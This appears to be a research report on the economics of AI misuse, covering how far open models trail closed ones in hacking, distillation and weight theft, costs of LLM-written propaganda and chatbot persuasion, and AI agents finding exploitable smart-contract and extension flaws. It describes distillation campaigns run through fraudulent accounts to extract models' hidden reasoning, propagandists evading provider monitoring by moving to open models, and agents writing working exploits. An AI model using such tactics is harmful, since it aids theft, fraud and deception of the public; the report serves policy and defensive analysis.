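| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
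| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so an analyst cannot assume the same four-month lag in biology, for example. Even within hacking, the lag was longer on the long network attack than on the short tasks, although AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

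A model a few months behind the leaders can be much less capable if the leaders have recently improved a lot. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Ten runs are a small sample, but if the runs cost the same, K3 would cost about seven times as much per completed attack as the best closed model. In another test, in which models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits, K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 attempts. The strongest models reached it in 20 of 41 on average.

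Analysts disagree about whether open models have caught up since then. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI has recorded. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two newer American models at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting flaws, in tests that its developer, Z.ai, reported in August. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned at the end of September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos. If Anthropic meant the April version of Mythos, the lag was about four months. Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months is more independent, because Z.ai was promoting its own product and Anthropic was describing a competitor's.

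### Training a copy on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a competitor can distill a stronger model without permission. The competitor opens many accounts, sends the model huge numbers of similar questions, and uses the replies either as examples for its own model to imitate or as tasks for further training. Anthropic believes this takes a fraction of the time and money that independent development would.

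DeepSeek's work gives some idea of how good a copy can be. In 2025 the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese firm Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek had generated while developing R1. The copy scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error instead, it scored only 47%. But a mathematics contest is a narrow test, and a copy learns mainly what its training examples cover.

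The copier still needs a model to start from. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it described in February 2026. At 10,000 tokens each (a generous guess), they would total 160 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale can improve a working model but cannot replace pre-training, so the copier has to pay for pre-training or download an open model that somebody else has trained.

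Anthropic did not publish what the copiers spent. At invented prices of 10 cents or $1 per exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million or $16 million. The higher figure is almost three times the rent for V3's final training run, so distillation may save little on computing. It saves more on research, because the copier can skip many of the experiments the original developer ran to learn how to get good answers.

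Accusations made in 2026 suggest how large such campaigns are. In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to evade its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its own small copies, so those exchanges alone are unlikely to explain how good its models are.

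Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and reports from other firms, but most of this evidence is in its own records. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it used the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, as Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Liu adds that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims. None of the three companies had answered Anthropic when TechInformed published its account. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet, and Alibaba did not reply to the state-run Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry researcher who called distillation a common technique and the charge an attempt to hold China back.

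K3 is the most disputed case. The White House accused Moonshot of making it by distilling Fable, another of Anthropic's models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead. On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes how more than 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July to try to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar requests, and believes that a core group of them was connected to Moonshot. The campaign began on 1 July but peaked after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so the requests at its peak could not have contributed to that release.

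Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, and then trained Kimi on the replies. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which relays a Bloomberg report, notes that China's commerce ministry had said earlier American accusations of large-scale distillation had no "factual or legal basis".

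Even some of the accusers describe the copies as imperfect. An April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that copied models could appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to a summary by ASIS International. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so badly at writing exploits. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many such requests from the public, so a copier collects few useful answers. The institutes that tested K3 had switched off these safeguards on the American models, which a copier with an ordinary account could not do. If this explanation is right, distillation spreads ordinary coding and reasoning skills faster than the most dangerous ones.

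### Stealing the weights

A thief gets an exact copy of the best model, with no lag and no developer monitoring its use. RAND's five classes of attacker, with budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion, come from its report on this kind of theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report also defines five security levels, each meant to stop one more class of attacker than the level below.

A theft may cost far less than the attacker's budget. The cost depends mostly on the developer's defences. If a company can stop organised criminals but not a standard state operation, breaking in to steal its weights costs between $1 million and $10 million. An employee who already has access may spend almost nothing. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta announced the model.

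Theft attempts can also fail. If a $10 million operation has a one-in-five chance of success (an invented figure), each success costs $50 million on average. That is about the same as Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for GPT-4's final training run, but far less than the $800 million of hardware used for that run. The thief also avoids paying for the research. A state that has many chips but lacks the best methods gains the most from theft.

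The thief may not get the software that runs the model efficiently, and will not get later improvements. At the lags in the table, an open model will match the stolen one within four to eight months, so theft only gets the thief those capabilities that much sooner.

### What it costs to run the model

A standard server holds eight GPUs. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, a range that begins at the rent DeepSeek assumed for V3, eight of them running all year cost

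8 × 8,760 hours × $2 to $3 = about $140,000 to $210,000

Each extra dollar of hourly rent per GPU adds about $70,000 a year. Assuming the operator also pays $100,000 for half an engineer's time and $5,000 for storage, the yearly total is $245,000 to $315,000. The rent normally covers repairs and electricity. Buying the eight GPUs at the earlier assumed price of $40,000 each would cost $320,000, equal to 18 to 27 months' rent, and the owner would have to maintain them.

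A large model may not fit on one server. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 per chip. A model stored at one byte per parameter needs a gigabyte for every billion parameters, plus some working space. V3, with 671 billion parameters, is slightly too big at one byte per parameter, but it fits if the operator compresses it to half a byte, which may reduce its quality. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and needs several servers even with that compression.

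| Model | Memory for the weights | H100s, in servers of eight | Yearly rent at $2–3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, half a byte per parameter | 336 GB | 8 | $140,000–210,000 |
| K3, half a byte per parameter | 1,400 GB | 24 | $420,000–630,000 |
| K3, one byte per parameter | 2,800 GB | 40 | $700,000–1,050,000 |

Newer chips have more memory, so an operator would need fewer of them, but each rents for more.

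A yearly bill is the right measure for a company that serves customers every day, but an attacker may need the model only briefly. At $16 to $24 an hour for eight GPUs, the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur covers about two days, and the professional's $10,000 covers between two and a half and four weeks. Hosting costs alone would not stop either of them from using a model the size of V3, assuming they have the skill to set it up.

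Most users never host a model, because they can pay a provider by the token. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.2 as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. AISI estimated that running one of its simulated network attacks with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 for 100 million tokens. Renting a single server for a year costs $140,000, which would pay for about 3,000 such runs, or eight a day. An attacker who makes fewer runs than that gets little financial benefit from a private server. However, a provider can monitor its customers and close their accounts, so much of what many attackers spend on hosting is for privacy.

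The cost of hosting a model of a given ability also falls quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A good home computer may therefore be enough for an attacker who needs only the general performance of last year's best models.

### Why estimates of running costs disagree

Estimates of how fast AI's running costs are falling vary widely. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of reaching a given test score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a later paper by Gundlach and other MIT researchers, found that costs were falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Meanwhile, some companies' AI bills have risen.

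Part of the disagreement is about units. Epoch AI compared prices per token, while Gundlach and his colleagues compared what it cost to run a whole test, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Models that reason at length may use many times more tokens than older ones. For someone who wants a finished job, the relevant quantity is

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

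Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and a new one costs $1 (the numbers are invented). A task that takes 100,000 tokens then costs 10 cents instead of $1. But the new model can also attempt a much harder task that takes 20 million tokens and costs $20. An estimate based on the easy task will show a tenfold fall in price, while one based on spending on the hardest feasible task may show a rise.

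AISI's measurements also show that the price gap between two models can differ per token and per task. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so Opus cost 71 times as much. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 on average and V4-Pro 28 cents, so Opus cost only 45 times as much. V4-Pro probably used more tokens, or a more expensive mix of them. Opus 4.6 cost a little under twice as much as GLM-5.2 per run, but two and a half times as much per solved task. AISI used advertised prices and ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

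These comparisons cover only tasks that both models could do. For a long attack that an open model completes once in ten runs, the chance of success matters more than a small difference in token prices. An analyst estimating the cost of an attack should first choose a specific task, then measure the tokens used and the success rate. If attackers already have a model that can do the task, the cost of doing it will probably fall quickly. If the task needs the newest models, the cost may stay high for a while, because their developers charge more and the models may run for longer.

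### How many months withholding weights buys

On the evidence so far, keeping a model's weights private delays public access to an equivalent open model by about four to eight months. An open equivalent may take longer to appear after the model is completed if the developer also delays its release, as Anthropic did by restricting Mythos Preview to selected users, partly because people without access can't query the model to distil it.

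The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose attackers with a certain model would cause an extra $10 million of damage a year (again an invented figure), and an open equivalent will appear in six months. The delay alone prevents at most $5 million of damage. If defenders use the six months to fix half the weaknesses the model would exploit, withholding the weights also prevents $5 million of damage in each later year for as long as the fixes hold. For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and Heim and Pilz's "critical period" is the same idea.

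Securing a model's weights against theft also preserves the delay before an open equivalent is available. A theft gives the thief early access, and if the thief publishes the weights, everyone gets it. A criminal group that can wait for an open equivalent has little reason to spend $1 million on a theft. Strict security therefore matters most against states, which may value a short lead highly, and against anyone who might leak the weights for free.

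The lag could shrink or grow. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, while Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in 2026. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Axios reported that when Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, though by October Epoch AI was listing the model as the leading open-weight model for hacking. If Z.ai and its competitors kept such models closed, the best downloadable model would fall further behind each month, and attackers would have more reason to pay for distillation or theft.

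## Propaganda written by language models

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a population believes, often through fake social media accounts and invented news sites. Until recently, people wrote all the text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint report by Stanford Internet Observatory, Georgetown University and OpenAI, describes the fear that language models would replace those writers and let campaigns grow. Some researchers doubted that language models could be cheaper than badly paid writers, and participants in a 2020 workshop agreed that somebody should investigate. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) worked out what each method costs.

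### The price of a post

Musser estimates the cost of short social media posts of about 40 tokens. Without AI, a post costs the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts they write in an hour. With AI, a language model drafts the posts, and a person reads each draft and approves it, perhaps after a light edit, or discards it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 |
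| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5–25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post | 2–10 |
| IC | Computing cost of one draft | $0.0006–0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | Varied from 0 to 1 |
| λ | Chance that one draft leads the AI company to detect the propagandist | Varied |
| P | Cost of each detection | 0.5–2 hours' wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of a private model | Varied |

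The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, and the values of α come from studies of programmers who used AI to write code. AI is cheaper than a human writer when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

The left side is the cost of computing and reviewing one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 36.5 cents. Reviewing a model's draft is six times faster than writing a post, so it costs 6.1 cents, and computing adds about 1 cent per draft. If 75% of drafts are usable, each finished post costs 7.1 ÷ 0.75, or 9.4 cents. Using the model saves the propagandist 27 cents per post, or $2.7 million over ten million posts.

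Musser draws 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges instead of using midpoints. This gives an average of 44 cents for a human post and a saving of $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some states operate on this scale. Musser uses data that Twitter released on accounts it had removed to estimate that operations tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia each posted about 17 million tweets.

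### How reliable the model has to be

Computing costs so little compared with labour that using a model saves money roughly when p > 1/α, where p is the share of drafts that are usable and α is how many times faster a person can review drafts than write posts. If reviewing is four times as fast, more than one draft in four must be usable. Musser's average break-even point is also 25%, with an interval from 12% to 51%, and nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about α.

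The reviewing speeds are plausible for posts of about 30 words, since a reviewer has 40 seconds per draft at the midpoints. They are less plausible for an account that has to keep up a convincing personality for months. If checking each draft against the account's earlier posts makes reviewing only 1.5 times as fast as writing, more than two drafts in three must be usable for the model to save time.

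Even a perfect model with free computing would cut writing costs by only about 80% on average, because the reviewer still has to be paid. Removing the reviewer saves far more, bringing the cost of a post down to about a cent. Some propagandists seem to have done this. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network of fake news sites. One site published an article that ended with the language model's note about the aims of its "rewrite", so apparently nobody had read the article to the end before it was published.

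Writing is also only part of an operation's budget. Press reports put the 2014 budget of the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known producer of fake accounts, at $10 million, with about half probably spent on wages. If AI had cut the agency's wage bill by 70%, it would have saved 35% of the budget, and less if many of the staff did work other than writing. Musser warns that maintaining many fake accounts may cost more than writing their posts.

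### Monitoring when an open model is available

When an AI company detects a propagandist and closes the account, the propagandist has to open a new one. Musser estimates that this takes a worker half an hour to two hours and costs $6.84 on average, though he admits the estimate may be generous.

Good monitoring can remove the whole advantage of AI if the propagandist's only alternative is human writers. To do this for a model that is right 75% of the time, the company would need about a 4% chance of detecting the propagandist on each draft (with an interval from 0.9% to 12%). Below about 0.1% per draft, monitoring makes little difference.

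The result changes if the propagandist can download an open-weight model. Let p₁ be the share of usable drafts from the commercial model and p₂ the share from the open one. The propagandist stays with the commercial model only while

λP < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

With p₁ at 75%, p₂ at 70% and everything else at its midpoint, the right side is half a cent. One detection in about 1,350 drafts is enough to make the propagandist switch to the open model. After the switch, stricter monitoring adds no further cost, so monitoring can raise the cost of a campaign by at most the extra cost of using the open model.

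For ten million posts, this inequality puts the maximum at about $100,000 on average. In his summary, Musser gives $740,000 for an open model with 70% reliability, which is hard to reconcile with his inequality if the commercial model's reliability is 75%. Elsewhere he gives less than $250,000 for an open model that is 90% as reliable as the commercial one. All of these sums are well below the $3 million that AI saves.

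Real operations have since switched as Musser predicted. Recorded Future found that CopyCop had stopped relying on Western AI services and was probably writing its articles with two uncensored versions of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider operation also ran Chinese models on its own machines.

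Other propagandists still use monitored models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Musser had suggested that some propagandists would choose a convenient tool over the cheapest one. Detection can do them much more harm than the loss of two hours' wages. The Chinese user had asked ChatGPT to edit internal status reports, and OpenAI used them to publish an account of the operation's staffing and tactics. Musser's P does not include this kind of loss.

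### Why states rarely need a model of their own

A state could avoid monitoring by training its own model. Musser assumes that this costs $4.6 million, an estimate for GPT-3, and that the model's drafts are always usable. The alternative is to spend $600 adapting an open model whose drafts are usable 85% of the time. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, the state's own model saves about 1.25 cents per post, so it recovers its cost after roughly 370 million posts. The average break-even point across Musser's random draws is 410 million posts, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion.

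Few operations are that large. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop at one point published more than 19,000 articles a month. At that rate, even if each article counts as 20 posts, CopyCop would need about 90 years to reach 410 million posts. One study estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but Musser notes that scattered officials write these, and none of them would recover the cost of training a model.

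If the new model needs no human reviewer, however, it saves about 43 cents per post compared with human writers and pays for itself after 10.7 million posts. To justify the expense, a state would also have to expect that nobody would soon release an open model that could do the same. That expectation would probably be wrong, because open models trail the leaders by only four to eight months on most measures.

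### Which of the 2023 inputs are out of date

Musser used OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4, $60 per million tokens, which made a 40-token post cost 0.24 cents. The same post costs less than 0.02 cents at the $4.40 per million tokens that Z.ai charges for GLM-5.2. The lower price barely affects the results, because computing was already a small part of the total cost. Even free computing would only lower the average break-even point from 25% to about 20% and add about $160,000 to the $3 million saving.

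Better writing matters more. In one experiment that Musser used as evidence on quality, GPT-3 stayed on topic in 16 of 18 articles. People should need to reject and check less of what newer models write. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models that run on ordinary hardware and concluded that fully automated production of influence content was already within reach. It also found that the invented personalities wrote so consistently that this might help defenders detect them.

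Better open models also reduce the cost that monitoring can impose. If the commercial model produced usable posts 95% of the time and the open one 93% (invented figures), monitoring could add only about $20,000 to the cost of ten million posts. The $600 estimate for adapting an open model may also be too high, since people already share uncensored versions.

The $4.6 million estimate for training may be too low. The earlier estimate for a follower of DeepSeek-V3 was $7 million to $22 million plus salaries, and at $22 million the break-even point rises to almost 2 billion posts. Musser's wage data are from 2014 to 2022 and cover only Russia. Higher wages would increase the savings from using a model but hardly change how reliable it needs to be, because they raise the cost of both writing and reviewing posts.

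### From posts to persuaded people

A propagandist usually wants to change people's minds, and a cheap post may change nobody's. The cost per person persuaded is therefore a more useful measure. It is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both parts for chatbots and for video advertising. They ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The second experiment used a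 newer Claude model, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and two more issues, and the chatbot again did no better than the advertisements.

Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to get an audience for a chatbot. They advertised it on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 payment for taking part, and priced the same conversation on Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys.

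| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Computing accounts for only about 5 cents of each conversation. Nearly all the rest went on getting somebody to talk to the chatbot.

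Chatbots come out cheaper than the video advertisement only because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the survey results. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbots. At 14%, the video costs about $7 per person persuaded, and it costs less than even the cheapest chatbot if it keeps more than about 2% of its effect. "Persuaded" means only that one more person agreed with a policy in a survey. Chen and colleagues call this a vote, but they didn't measure voting.

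Chatbots were also harder to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods. They also criticised OpenAI for basing its o1 model's "medium" persuasion risk rating mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, because such opinions rarely match changes in attitude.

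### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

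| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Eight hours' paid research, choice of topics | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 4.1 |

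The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, so a propagandist loses little persuasive effect by not checking facts.

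This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found no advantage for chatbots. They told their chatbot to listen and build rapport, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. They also compared chatbots with polished videos, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared them with people typing.

A fourth study measured donations. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some spoke with canvassers who were paid £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. These canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

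When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation. If Chen and colleagues' 13-point effect faded by the same proportion, the cheapest chatbot would cost about $125 per person still persuaded by then, instead of $48. A propagandist would have to reach people shortly before an election or keep talking to them.

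### Paying for an audience

The main objection to calling AI a breakthrough for propagandists is that text was never their main expense. Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that 1,000 views of a video advertisement cost about $50 in the 2024 election season. If a propagandist paid that much to show one post to 1,000 people, writing and showing it would cost $50.44 with a human writer and about $50.13 with AI, a saving of 0.6%.

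Recent operations support this objection. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and concluded that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Even with AI, the Chinese operation employed at least hundreds of people and ran thousands of fake accounts. CopyCop created more than 300 websites in 2025, but Recorded Future found that only six of 35 sites aimed at the United States had carried the network's original stories or been mentioned on social media. CopyCop still reaches large audiences, mainly because sympathetic influencers spread its stories.

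Distribution may get cheaper too. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real supporters post from their own accounts and AI gives each of them a different message. The organiser then doesn't have to pay staff to maintain fake personalities. This works only for a cause that already has willing supporters, and the organiser still has to recruit and coordinate them.

The objection is weaker for personal conversation, which needs new text for every person. Hackenburg and colleagues paid both ordinary persuaders and the people being persuaded about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80 per person, excluding fees and waiting time. Replacing the human persuader with AI, at perhaps 5 pence of computing, roughly halves the total cost and raises the attitude change from 4.7 points to 12.9. Each point of change then costs about a fifth as much. Almost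 all the remaining cost is payment for the audience's time, which AI does not reduce.

Fraudsters already pay for such conversations. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators bought social media advertisements to attract Indonesian men, then used a chatbot and human staff to persuade them to send money. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. A propagandist earns nothing directly from changing someone's opinion, so the same method makes financial sense only when a few people's opinions matter a great deal, as in a close election.

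The cost of finding an audience falls most for whoever controls a chatbot that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, while an outside propagandist has to pay for each of those conversations or find another way to start them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

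## AI agents that search software for flaws

A flaw in software that holds money is easier to value than an opinion changed by propaganda, because a thief can take the money and count it. Several research groups have used AI agents to look for such flaws and published what the computing cost. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading code, running programs and using the results to decide what to try next. The flaws are called vulnerabilities, and a program that takes advantage of one is an exploit.

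Published costs range from less than a dollar to almost $20,000. Much of the difference comes from how much the agent had to search before it found the flaw.

### The accounts of one search

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and carry out trades, loans and payments without an intermediary. Their code is often public, and a mistake in it can let a stranger withdraw other people's money. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application built on smart contracts.

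Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts in a project run by Anthropic's fellowship scheme and MATS, a training programme for researchers. They used simulated copies of the blockchain, so no real money moved. On 3 October 2025 they gave the agents 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Their financial figures for GPT-5 cover one attempt per contract.

| Item | Amount |
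|---|---|
| Contracts scanned | 2,849 |
| Total bill for using the model | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Flaws found | 2 |
| Cost per flaw | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

The whole search therefore made a profit of $218. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws worth the same total, but Xiao and colleagues calculated the profit using GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run. The profit margin was about 6%, so a model that cost 7% more to run would have made a loss from the same flaws.

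The search would also have lost money if it had found only one of the two flaws. With only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, it would have lost nearly $1,000, and with only the smaller, worth about $1,200, it would have lost about $2,300. If a search of this size finds two flaws on average, and each contract's outcome is independent of the others, about 41% of such searches will find one or none. Two finds are also too few to estimate the cost per flaw precisely. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the cost per flaw between about $500 and $14,000.

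The amount a thief gets depends mainly on how much money the contract holds that day. Xiao and colleagues calculate that in June, when the contract held more money, the larger flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 and the search would have made a profit of more than $15,000. They also compared past thefts with several measures of code complexity and found almost no relationship.

Their announcement opens with a much larger sum, $4.6 million. To get it, they gave agents 34 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The agents produced working exploits for 19 of them, and the $4.6 million is the total of the most that any agent took from each. Two contracts account for 92% of it. All 34 contracts were already known to be vulnerable, so the figure does not account for the cost of searching for vulnerable ones, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that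 they cannot calculate a profit from contracts chosen in this way. They also report that the revenue on these contracts doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but that trend depends heavily on when a model first exploited the two contracts that account for most of the money.

### What the bill for the model omits

The $3,476 covers only part of the operating cost, because it leaves out the time of whoever supervises the search. It also leaves out the work of building the agent and the simulated blockchain. At an assumed $100 an hour, a little over two hours of skilled work would use up the $218.

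A real theft would involve further expenses and risks that a simulation does not. The simulation gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency to work with, but a real thief would have to own or borrow any money the theft required. The thief would also have to pay transaction fees and hide the proceeds, and would risk arrest.

Other people are looking for the same flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the larger flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to the owners. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An agent that finds a flaw second earns nothing, but the accounts are calculated as if it always comes first.

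Some omissions make the estimated cost too high. Xiao and colleagues call their operating cost a rough upper bound because they used simple filters to choose contracts, and an attacker could use better ones. Even the simple filters saved a lot of money by cutting 9.4 million contracts to the 23,500 that had been traded recently and had readable code, and then to the 2,849 that had at least $1,000 available for trading. Scanning all 23,500 at $1.22 each would have cost almost $29,000, and the extra contracts held too little to be worth robbing.

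The cost of a search should also fall as models improve. Over four generations of Claude, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same share, it would be about $1,040, and a single find of either size would cover it. The actual saving may be smaller, because Xiao and colleagues measured the drop only on successful exploits, and most of their money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. An agent that needs fewer tokens to write an exploit may still need just as many to conclude that a contract is sound. Wider use of such agents would also leave fewer easy flaws for later searches to find.

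### Why small targets become worth attacking

The contracts in the search held modest sums, and a skilled human would probably not have spent days on any of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why attackers have tended to ignore small targets and why AI may change that. They put the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money as

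value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

A program with 10,000 users is usually less well defended than one with 10 million, so it costs less to attack, but not a thousand times less, because the attacker still has to learn how the program works. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software. So do honest researchers, who get more recognition and larger rewards for finding flaws there. Large companies pay bounties to people who report flaws, while small projects often have no one to receive a report. As a result, much of the world's less popular software has never been examined for flaws.

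Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of all 200 for $270 and reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were serious. That comes to about $14 of computing per confirmed flaw, or $90 per serious one. They judged that such attacks were not yet profitable, noting that even companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for a flaw of the same general type.

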